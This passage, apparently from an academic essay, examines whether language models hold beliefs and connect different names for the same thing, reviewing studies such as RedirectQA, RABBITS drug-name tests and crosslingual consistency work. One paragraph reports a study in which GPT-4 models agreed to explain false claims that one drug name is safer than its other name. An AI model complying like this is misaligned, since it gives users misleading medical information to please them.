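Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't connect what it says to the world. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it over the cable. The octopus has never come across anything like it, and Bender and Koller think it could not understand the message.

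Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they offer several replies to the general argument. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes a model's activations, so a causal chain connects cats to the activations. A representation also need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer represents a coming storm, but falling pressure causes both the storm and the reading. Finally, many models now process images as well as text, so the argument would not apply to them.

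If externalism is right, the first reply is enough to show that lack of sensory contact does not rule out reference. The octopus may understand very little about catapults, but people also refer to things they barely understand.

Determining what a particular state is about is harder. Chalmers divides the main principles for doing so into two groups. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with in suitable conditions, such as those in training. Under use principles, it represents whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards. Many theorists now combine the two.

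The choice between externalism and a use theory could matter for "Jack Back". The history of the name leads to Guetta. But suppose Pythia-12B's "Jack Back" state only produces answers that would suit some actor. A strict use theory then gives little reason to say that the state is about Guetta. If it isn't, there is no Frege case, because only one of the two states is about him. An externalist can answer that, by the same reasoning, a person whose beliefs about "Jack Back" were mostly false would not be thinking about Guetta either. This is a good answer if a model's states inherit their reference from names as a person's thoughts do, but that assumption extends externalism from words to activations.

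Externalism also makes referential content harder to detect. Chalmers discusses Hilary Putnam's example of a planet where a different liquid that looks just like water takes its place. The people there also use the word "water", but it refers to that liquid, even if they are internally identical to us. If the same is true of models, we cannot determine what their states refer to from weights and activations alone.

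Chalmers suggests that we could add facts about the model's environment, or settle for what he calls narrow content, which depends only on internal states. With narrow content, we might describe a state as being about "the clear liquid around here" instead of water. A Russellian needs the facts about the environment, because narrow content leaves out what makes "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" refer to the same person.

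### Internal representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein use two tests for beliefs and desires. The first is whether a model has internal representations of the world. From existing theories they collect five conditions on a representation:

- it carries information about the world;
- it affects what the system does;
- it takes part in reasoning of a familiar kind;
- its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents;
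- it came about through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained programs called probes to work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using the information the probes found.

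Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this and similar work that models represent the world. They also mention contrary evidence, including a suggestion that Othello-GPT chooses moves by thousands of separate rules rather than a few general principles. The experiment is further limited as evidence about Frege cases because each square has only one name in the lists of moves. We therefore can't use it to learn whether a model represents a thing once or once for each of its names.

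The second test is whether a model has stable dispositions to act. This matters especially to interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think producing text can count as acting, since someone who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

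Against this, they note that users set the agents' goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The objection about goals seems the least serious. A nurse who is told to keep a patient off ibuprofen got her aim from someone else, but she still has a reason to warn the patient.

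Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as ways of pursuing one goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

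Neither reply works well for names. In variant C, the assistant fails to warn the patient about Norvadine and then warns her about ibuprofen in the same conversation, so we cannot assign the two responses to different sessions. And a model that wanted to please its user would have no obvious motive for calling Jack Back an actor.

Frege cases suggest another reply, which is that the assistant has one goal throughout but has not connected what it learned about the drug under one name with what it learned under the other. This reply works only if the assistant's responses under each name are fairly stable. Chalmers thinks that consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests a false belief. When the answer varies with the prompt, the system may have no stable belief, or only what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". So a model that always answers "DJ" for Guetta and "actor" for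 Jack Back is a better candidate for a Frege case than one whose answers vary under both names.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong, but the evidence for the dispositions that beliefs and desires require is inconclusive.

### Standards for belief, and what inconsistent answers do to them

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but we can't pay a model if it wins. We can, however, inspect and change its activations in a way that we can't with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose that such a tag is belief-like to the extent that it satisfies four conditions, which they call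 accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If a model tagged "Jack Back is a DJ" as false, that would be one error among many correct tags. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require accuracy on every subject, so sentences about obscure pseudonyms might not belong in the test.

Coherence requires the tags to be roughly consistent with one another and to work for combinations of sentences. Sentences with the same meaning should also get the same tag, so a model should not tag "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false.

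Inconsistent answers seem to threaten coherence most, but how much depends on what content is. If content is only referential, "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" have the same content, and a model that tags them differently fails the coherence condition. If content includes senses, the model may just not know that Guetta is Jack Back. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure beliefs about the state of the world that a sentence expresses, which suggests the referential reading. But in their examples, anyone who understands both sentences can see that they agree. Lois Lane clearly has beliefs, yet she would fail the referential version of the condition with "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly". A Russellian should therefore require the same tag for sentences with the same content only when their representations are coordinated.

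Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way across subjects. A model can meet this requirement and still give inconsistent answers, since a single system of tags could mark one Guetta sentence as true and the other as false. It would count against uniformity if researchers could find the tag for famous names but not for obscure ones. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that models seem to mark truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

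The last condition, use, is that the tag guides the model's output. If a model tags "Jack Back is a DJ" as false and answers "actor", the tag can help explain the answer. If it answers "actor" despite tagging the sentence as true, something else is producing the answer, and the condition fails in that case. We cannot tell from the wrong answer alone which has happened.

Finding such a tag is difficult. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a representation that meets their conditions.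 If none does, they think describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers wants to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, a project he calls propositional interpretability. This requires knowing more than which concepts are active in a system, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that predicts a war is very different from one that aims to cause one.

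David Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", keeping a record of a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log would be close to a list of rationalising explanations.

The entries that belong in the log of a model like Pythia-12B depend on what propositions are. Chalmers starts from a standard view that propositions are structures made up of concepts. If "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" express different concepts, the log would have separate entries for the two, much as a Fregean would expect. He also mentions the view that propositions are sets of possible worlds. On that view, if names simply stand for their bearers, the two Guetta sentences express the same proposition, as they do for a Russellian. Referential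 content is coarser than structures of concepts. It is finer than sets of possible worlds because it distinguishes between mathematical truths.

Chalmers's "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, may have objects other than traditional propositions. He counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings as a generalized attitude, and this representation can be accurate or inaccurate even if no sentence captures it. His framework allows a language model's states to have referential content, but gives no reason to think that they have only referential content.

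### Whether the mechanism makes beliefs redundant

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common argument that we shouldn't attribute beliefs to language models because all they do is predict the next word. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but it produced people who keep track of what is true, at least some of the time. Keeping track of the truth could similarly help a model predict text.

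Sceptics have a better argument, which starts from the inconsistent answers. Suppose the training text often puts "David Guetta" near "DJ" but rarely puts "Jack Back" near it, and the weights reflect this. That would explain both of Pythia-12B's answers without mentioning any belief about the man. Adding that the model believes Guetta is a DJ seems to predict nothing more. Similarly, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, gravity explains far more than the claim that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground.

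Experiments that edit a model's supposed beliefs give the sceptic some support. Chalmers describes work in which researchers changed a middle layer of a model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if it had acquired a belief. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", such a model did not continue with "The Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions.

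Chalmers answers the general worry about redundancy by allowing several explanations of the same output. A description of the computation will often predict the output better, but it may be too complicated for people to follow. It also doesn't explain why the system acted, and it can miss patterns that we can see by describing the system's goals and its picture of the world. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about people. Cell biology might explain why someone bought a coffee, but she could still have bought it because she wanted coffee.

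This answers the claim that a mechanism always makes beliefs redundant, but it doesn't show that talk of beliefs captures any useful pattern in a particular model. For a small model that answers one quiz question, the sceptic's explanation may be enough. Beliefs are more useful for explaining an assistant that warns a patient about ibuprofen, suggests another painkiller and checks the labels of other medicines, because one belief and one goal connect all three outputs.

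The question about reference requires only a fairly weak assumption. We assume that some of a model's internal states are about things in the world, at least partly because of how people have used the names in its training text. We also assume that these states guide the model's outputs in ways that would tend to achieve some goal if the states were accurate. The goal can come from an instruction, and the states need not be conscious or even mental. They have referential content, but may also have senses or semantic coordination. If a model has no such states, its inconsistent answers are neither exceptions nor counterexamples to (R), because (R) does not apply to it.

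## How consistently models answer under different names

Pythia-12B's answers about David Guetta and Jack Back are only one example, and anyone who tries enough names will find a few pairs that get inconsistent answers. To find out how often the name makes a difference, Nishida and colleagues built RedirectQA, a dataset of questions about people and things, with at least two names for each.

### How RedirectQA works

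The names come from Wikipedia redirects, which editors set up to take readers from one title to another. "NYT", for example, redirects to "The New York Times". Editors also sort redirects into categories, such as initialisms for "NYT" and birth names for "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", which redirects to "Stevie Wonder".

Some redirects are not other names for the same thing. For example, a book's title may redirect to its author. Nishida and colleagues therefore chose 33 suitable categories by hand. They also left out any alternative name that also named something else in Wikidata, the database that supplied their facts, because a model could otherwise lose marks for a correct answer about a namesake.

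The dataset has 14,672 facts of up to 16 kinds, such as people's occupations and birthplaces. These give 15,888 pairs, each with the article's title and one alternative name. The question and the right answer are the same for both names.

Ten of the 13 models have public training text: four sizes of Pythia, four of OLMo 2 and two of OpenSciRef. The others are Qwen 3 30B-A3B, Llama 3.1 8B and a July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All 13 are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and there seem to be no published RedirectQA results for those stronger models.

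Before each question, the model saw 15 sample questions with answers, all about other kinds of fact. Its answer counted as right if it contained any accepted name for the correct answer. A pair is consistent if the model is right under both names or wrong under both, and it flips if the model is right under only one. So a pair is consistent even if the model calls a DJ an actor under one name and a painter under the other.

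### How to read a flip rate

In a hypothetical example, a model is right 40% of the time under one name and 30% under the other. If its two answers were independent, it would be right only under the first name in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of pairs and only under the second in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so 46% of pairs would flip. A lower flip rate suggests that the names are linked, although the rate can't fall below 10%, the difference between the two accuracies.

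A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model's answers under two names are linked, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 70% of them right under the first name and 50% under the second. It gets 10% of the hard ones right under either name, so its overall accuracies are 40% and 30%. If the answers are independent within each half, 50% of the easy questions and 18% of the hard ones flip, or 34% overall. That is 12 points lower than the 46% expected if the answers were independent and all the questions were equally hard.

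We can apply this to the preliminary test of Pythia-12B, in which 23.7% of pairs flipped. For that test, Nishida and colleagues added alternative names to PopQA, an older set of questions. The 14,489 pairs divide as follows:

| | Right under the article title | Wrong under the article title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

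Pythia-12B was right 49% of the time under the title and 34% under the alternative name. If the answers had been independent, about 50% of pairs would have flipped between right and wrong, and the lowest possible rate was about 15%. The actual rate was 26 points below the independent rate and much closer to the minimum. Differences in difficulty probably explain some of this gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

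The flip rate also makes the model look more consistent than it is, because the model was wrong under both names in almost half of the pairs. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, avoids this problem by counting only claims that a model gets right in English. Among the questions that Pythia-12B got right under the article title, it kept the right answer 60% of the time when the name changed. Among those it got wrong, changing the name led to a right answer only 8% of the time. Nishida and colleagues also report these two groups separately in their main results.

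### Aliases, spelling variants and errors

All 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini and the other two trained to follow instructions, gave inconsistent answers on some pairs. Larger models tended to be more consistent in several families, but there were exceptions. The pattern was much the same when Nishida and colleagues reworded the questions.

Models were most consistent with spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop. For example, Pythia-12B correctly gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". Models were much less consistent with aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, generally fell in between.

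The good results for spelling variants are weak evidence about how models handle Frege cases. Someone who reads "J M Coetzee" without the full stops is reading the same name, so she doesn't need to discover that two names refer to one person. Frederica's problem involves two completely different names, and pairs like hers are among the aliases, where models did worse.

Shared words may matter even among aliases and abbreviations. Initialisms were especially hard for models, while longer versions of a name were easier, possibly because they contain words that help the model find the fact. An initialism has few such clues and can also stand for several things.

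Pythia-12B got 608 pairs right only under the alternative name, as with Pepillo II, whose official name led it to the wrong sport. Nishida and colleagues conclude that the title Wikipedia's editors prefer isn't always the name that works best for a model. Some of these right answers may have been guesses, but where they weren't, the model had the fact and failed to produce it under the official name.

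### How often the names occur in the training text

If a model learned about each name separately, its accuracy under a name should depend on how often that name occurs in its training text. If it combined what it learned under all of a person's names, the total number of mentions should also matter. To compare these possibilities, Nishida and colleagues counted the mentions under each name and under all names together, using a program that finds mentions of people and things in a text and matches each one to a Wikipedia article.

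People with many mentions in total also tend to have many under any one name, so simple correlations can't separate the two counts. Nishida and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely each count is related to accuracy after adjusting for the other. The table gives their results for the ten models with public training text. The counts are on a logarithmic scale, and a value of 0 means no linear relation.

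| Model | Article titles: all mentions | Article titles: this name only | Alternative names: all mentions | Alternative names: this name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.161 | −0.050 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.124 | −0.008 | 0.114 | 0.051 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.141 | −0.013 | 0.124 | 0.066 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef 0.4B | 0.197 | −0.084 | 0.133 | 0.080 |
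| OpenSciRef 1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | −0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

In every model, the total number of mentions correlates with accuracy even after controlling for the frequency of the name in the question. For alternative names, the name's own frequency usually matters too. This is evidence against models learning about each name in isolation, and it is why Nishida and colleagues think access to a fact is partly shared between names.

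However, the evidence is fairly weak. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the variation that the other count leaves unexplained. Facts about frequently mentioned people might also be easier to guess, for instance if more of these people have common occupations. The analysis of Pythia covers only 4,284 of the 30,560 fact-name combinations, because it includes only names that the program found at least once in the training text. This excludes the rarest aliases, where we would most expect a model to fail. When Nishida and colleagues kept only alternative names with more than ten mentions, the total still correlated with accuracy in every model.

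The OLMo 2 results don't suggest that larger models depend less on the particular name. For alternative names, the figure for all mentions falls from 0.125 in the smallest model to 0.065 in the largest, while the figure for the name itself rises. This could be partly because larger models have learned more about people who are rarely mentioned.

### Brand and generic drug names

Drugs usually have a generic name and one or more brand names, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of medical exam questions. Two physicians removed questions where the replacement made the meaning unclear. The resulting test is called RABBITS.

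Accuracy fell by about four points on average. Llama-3-70B went from 76.6% to 69.7%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%, while Gemini 1 Pro improved by four points. These differences give only the minimum flip rates. At least 6.9% of Llama-3-70B's pairs flipped, and the true rate is higher if any of its answers changed from wrong to right.

The larger models still scored over 97% when Gallifant and colleagues asked them to match brand and generic names in a multiple-choice test. But the models had probably seen the brand names much less often than the generic ones. In the Pile, Pythia's training text, the median generic name in the researchers' list occurs about 28,000 times and the median brand name 19 times.

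Some models had probably seen the exam questions before. Gallifant and colleagues found that 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those in MedMCQA overlapped with Dolma, a public collection of training text. A version of OLMo trained only on Dolma scored no lower on MedQA when the drug names changed, but three points lower on MedMCQA. Perhaps a model that remembers the rest of a question can answer it whatever the drug is called. If so, RABBITS makes models look less sensitive to drug names than they are.

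*When helpfulness backfires* reports a later experiment in which users asked for false comparisons, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused in 47 cases and correctly explained that both names refer to the same drug.

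The models may have connected the names all along and complied because their training rewards doing what users ask, which is how *When helpfulness backfires* explains the result. Their compliance therefore doesn't show that they needed the prompt to remind them of the connection. Exam questions are better evidence of whether models connect the names, because going along with a mistake is not rewarded there.

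A model may also answer correctly about a drug by relying on the ending of its generic name, which brand names usually lack. Mo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B by having it choose the right definition of each drug from a list. It was right for 80% of the drugs for which it relied mainly on the ending and 79% of those for which it relied mainly on the whole name. Its score therefore doesn't show which drugs it knows anything specific about.

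If a model answers correctly when a drug is called by its generic name but wrongly when it is called by its brand name, it may have guessed from the ending of the generic name and have no belief about the drug itself. Longer answers can show whether it guessed. When asked about antazoline, OLMo-3-7B described the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug whose name has the same ending.

### Names in different languages

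In 1979 Saul Kripke described a man called Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears that a city called "Londres" is beautiful and sincerely says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating it from French. He calls the city "London" and sincerely says, "London is not pretty." He doesn't take back what he said in French, because he doesn't know that London is Londres.

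Pierre believes London is pretty if we translate his French sentence, but believes it isn't if we go by his English one. He hasn't made a logical mistake, and no amount of reflection would show him that anything is wrong. Kripke thought there was no satisfactory answer to whether Pierre believes London is pretty. In terms of reference, Pierre has two beliefs about one city that can't both be true, so he is in a Frege case.

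We could discover Pierre's problem by asking him what "Londres" is in English. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, ran a similar test on 12 models in 17 languages. They tested each model on 2,619 facts in every language and separately asked it to translate the names involved. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency by dividing the number of facts a model got right in both by the number it got right in at least one.

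Models were more consistent between languages when they were better at translating the names of the things they were asked about. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation was above 0.7 for every model. Models were rarely highly consistent when they translated the names poorly, but good translation didn't guarantee consistency. The correlation could partly reflect how well a model handles each language in general, since a model that is poor at Hebrew will do badly at both tasks.

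Liu and colleagues also added the English name to questions in other languages, which substantially improved accuracy and consistency. This is a bit like telling Pierre that Londres is London. But the improvement doesn't prove that the model linked the two names, because it might have answered from the English one alone.

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024), an earlier study inspired by Frege, had GPT-3.5 translate or paraphrase the questions itself, so differences between its answers could not be due to someone else's translation errors. The study found many inconsistencies, even on simple facts. It compared the answers with each other rather than with the truth, so a model that names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in both English and German counts as consistent, although the capital is Rabat. This measure is more relevant to beliefs than RedirectQA's, which in such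 cases records only that both answers are wrong.

Other tests across languages may overstate how inconsistent models are. Many insert names into fixed templates, which can produce bad grammar. For example, one Russian template uses a masculine verb for the birth of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. Semenov and Sennrich found in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) that translating whole sentences instead raised Llama-2-7B's score from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 51% to 59% in Russian, but made almost no difference in Croatian. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that models also sometimes give the right answer in English when the test expects another language. Pierre's case involves neither bad grammar nor answers in the wrong language.

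Newer models still answer differently in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports unstable answers from four models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick. It compares repeated answers to each question, so its results don't depend on a single answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports noticeable differences across six languages in several models with more than 20 billion parameters. These models are newer than most of those in RedirectQA, but they are not the strongest of late 2026.

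### Asking whether two names belong to one person

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether the names refer to the same thing. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. But half of the false pairs differed from a true one by only one letter, and a person reading quickly might accept those too.

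Pythia-12B scored about the same on initialisms as on long names in this test, although models had much more trouble with initialisms in the questions about facts. If flips happened simply because Pythia-12B couldn't recognise that two names go together, we would expect it to do worst here on the kinds of name with the most flips.

A wrong "no" may also reflect how readily a model says "yes". Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as an official name and a pseudonym, and wrote each pair in the Latin alphabet and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. When they asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. In both scripts, it rejected over 99% of pairs that belonged to different people. Gemma-2-2b tended to say "yes" instead. In Devanagari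 it accepted 92% of the true pairs, but also 75% of the false ones.

Gopal and colleagues then added a constant to Qwen's score for "yes", which made it more likely to accept any pair. Its average accuracy on true and false pairs in Devanagari rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. So even before the change, its scores mostly separated the true pairs from the false ones, but its threshold for answering "yes" was too high.

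This doesn't show that Qwen knew who the people were. A simple program that only measured how similar the two names looked reached 93.3% on the same pairs, so Qwen's scores might depend largely on spelling. Either way, its 8.5% doesn't show that it failed to connect the other names.

### Four ways to read a flip

When a model answers "DJ" for David Guetta and "actor" for Jack Back, at least four things could have happened:

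- The model has no belief about what Guetta does under any name. It then has no knowledge that it fails to use when the name changes.
- It guessed the right answer, perhaps from a clue in the name or because the answer is a common one.
- It believes that Guetta is a DJ but doesn't recognise "Jack Back" as the name of anyone in particular.
- It has information about the man under both names and fails to connect them.

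A missing belief and a lucky guess often occur together, but not always. A model might firmly and wrongly believe that José García Castro plays baseball, yet guess "soccer" when asked about him by his nickname, Pepillo II, because it looks Spanish.

Only the failure to connect two ways of thinking about the same thing is a Frege case like Frederica's or Pierre's. Frederica has beliefs about Lady Gaga under that name. If she had never come across the name, she would have no second way of thinking about her neighbour, and her silence after the broadcast would be much less puzzling.

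Further questions can help distinguish these possibilities. If we ask about Guetta's job in several different ways and the model keeps answering "DJ", a lucky guess becomes less likely. If it can name Jack Back's records, it recognises the name. If it can do both and still calls Jack Back an actor, it has probably failed to connect the two names. It should then answer correctly once we tell it that Jack Back is Guetta, although telling it this would also help a model that had never seen the name.

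RedirectQA has only part of this evidence: two wordings of each question and, for Pythia-12B, the test of whether two names go together. The most likely explanation seems to be that Pythia-12B did not recognise the name Jack Back. Nothing in its answer suggests that it had any information about him, and "actor" may just be its usual guess, as with the baseball player whose name was misspelled.

The drug names are better candidates for a failure to connect, because the larger models in RABBITS could match almost all of them. But this makes the models less like Frederica and Pierre, who don't have the information that the two names they use refer to the same thing. The models could give that information when asked, and still did worse when a question used the brand name.

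## What inside a model connects two names

The larger models in RABBITS had the information connecting brand and generic names, but it didn't always affect their answers. Following a name through a model's layers shows how this can happen.

### How a model reads a name

A model usually receives a name as several tokens. "Mandelbrot", for example, may be split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", none of which stands for the mathematician. Each layer has two parts that help combine these tokens, attention and an MLP. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP then transforms the activations at each token separately.

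Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this process in Llama 2 7B. They artificially split English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, then compared the late activations for the split and whole versions. The two did not always match, even though the spelling was the same. "Advanced" matched well when split into "ad" and "vanced", but when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model continued with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

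To find where a model combines the pieces of a word, Busigin and Pinter paired splits that worked with splits that failed. "Poor" works as "po" and "or", while "error" fails as "err" and "or". Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the later activations towards those for "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. When the words shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP's output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The same pattern appeared in twelve models, though in some of them the process took up to ten layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some parts of attention in GPT-2 also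 link the pieces of two-token names.

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of a longer name the activations at its last token contain. They gave a model only those activations and trained a prompt to make it write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. One of them, Phi-2, reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, which suggests that models treat names as units. How often a name occurs in the training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

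Morand and colleagues counted "New York City" as a failure if the activations came from "NYC". This would be the most interesting kind of error for the question of what connects two names, because it would suggest that the model had linked the abbreviation to the city.

Once the model has a representation of what the name stands for, later layers retrieve the attribute that the question asks about, such as the man's occupation. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" have no word in common, so they start apart. After that, they could be related in any of these ways:

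- Both names lead to nearly the same activations in the early layers, and everything afterwards is the same.
- The activations stay different, but the middle layers retrieve the same stored fact from either.
- "Jack Back" first calls up "David Guetta", and the model then retrieves what it has stored under that name.
- The names never meet. If the model answers correctly under both, it has learned the fact twice.

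### Whether different names get a common representation

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for the first of these arrangements. They used about 160,000 English sentences that mention 7,877 things, such as people, places and teams. They gave each model every sentence twice, so that its activations at the second occurrence of a name could reflect the whole sentence. The researchers recorded the activations at the name's last token.

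They averaged the activations for all mentions of each thing to find its centre, then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Purity, P, is the share of mentions in a group that belong to the group's most common thing. Inverse purity, I, is the share of a thing's mentions that end up in its own group. They combined the two as 2PI/(P + I), which equals 1 only if the grouping is perfect.

They also measured how much a thing's names differ in spelling, and scored the grouping across all names, from similar to very different. The table gives these overall scores at three depths in each model.

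| Model | Before the first layer | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.377 | 0.663 | 0.645 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.290 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.290 | 0.839 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.441 | 0.833 | 0.665 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.305 | 0.826 | 0.662 |

In the four larger models, the representations of different names for one thing become more similar within the first eight layers and then less similar. Sakata and colleagues suggest the later layers are already preparing to predict the next word. Different things that share a name don't follow this pattern. Llama 2 7B separates the country of Georgia from the American state by layer 8, and its overall score for telling such namesakes apart is as high in the last layer as in layer 8.

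The grouping works less well for names like "Jack Back". GPT-2 was only slightly better than simple word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence and scored 0.611. All five models did noticeably worse when a thing's names had very little spelling in common. Llama 2 7B scored about 0.5 on cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

These scores probably overstate how closely the models themselves connect the names. Before measuring distances, Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the things named. They reduced the word vectors the same way, so the method can't explain the whole result. But activations can contain information that groups two names even if the model doesn't use it. The sentences may also have raised the scores, since two sentences about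 the same basketball team are likely to share other words, whichever name they use.

There is some evidence that models use the information. In one experiment, the activations for a name, such as "San Diego", were inserted into a question that asked Llama 2 13B which of two similar things they stood for. At the best layer, it chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, how well the activations separated a thing from others was only weakly correlated (0.18) with how often the model chose correctly.

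Sakata and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where they were headquartered, using several names for each. For 20 organisations that each had similar names, an average of 71% of the answers agreed with the most common answer. For 20 that each had very different names, the average was 39%. They take this as evidence that poorly grouped representations cause inconsistent answers, but the evidence is weak because the two sets contain different organisations, and those with very different names may be more obscure.

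All the sentences were in English, so the scores don't show whether a model would connect "London" and "Londres". *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that the middle layers of language models work with abstract concepts. If so, names from different languages could be connected there. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that models which translate names well also tend to answer consistently across languages, but a model could also translate well by storing pairs of words.

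### Changing a fact under one name

Researchers can test for a shared fact more directly by changing a model's answer about someone under one name, then asking about the same person under another name. Suppose we edit Pythia-12B so that it calls David Guetta a painter. If it also starts to call Jack Back a painter, the two names presumably lead to something in common inside the model.

Roi Cohen and colleagues included a test of this kind in RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark for methods of editing facts. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own benchmark with ten earlier ones, of which only RippleEdits tests other names for the thing whose fact has changed.

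In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) ran the test on two older models with six editing methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new fact, while ROME and MEMIT change the weights in a few chosen layers. IKE puts the new fact and examples in the prompt. SAKE and MEGA leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations whenever a separate detector classifies a question as being about the edited fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the edited question, to the same question with another name for the thing, and to questions that identify the thing by a description.

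| Method | GPT2-XL: edited question | GPT2-XL: other name | GPT2-XL: description | LLaMA2-7B: edited question | LLaMA2-7B: other name | LLaMA2-7B: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 25 | 0 | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| ROME | 96 | 53 | 0 | 99 | 73 | 4 |
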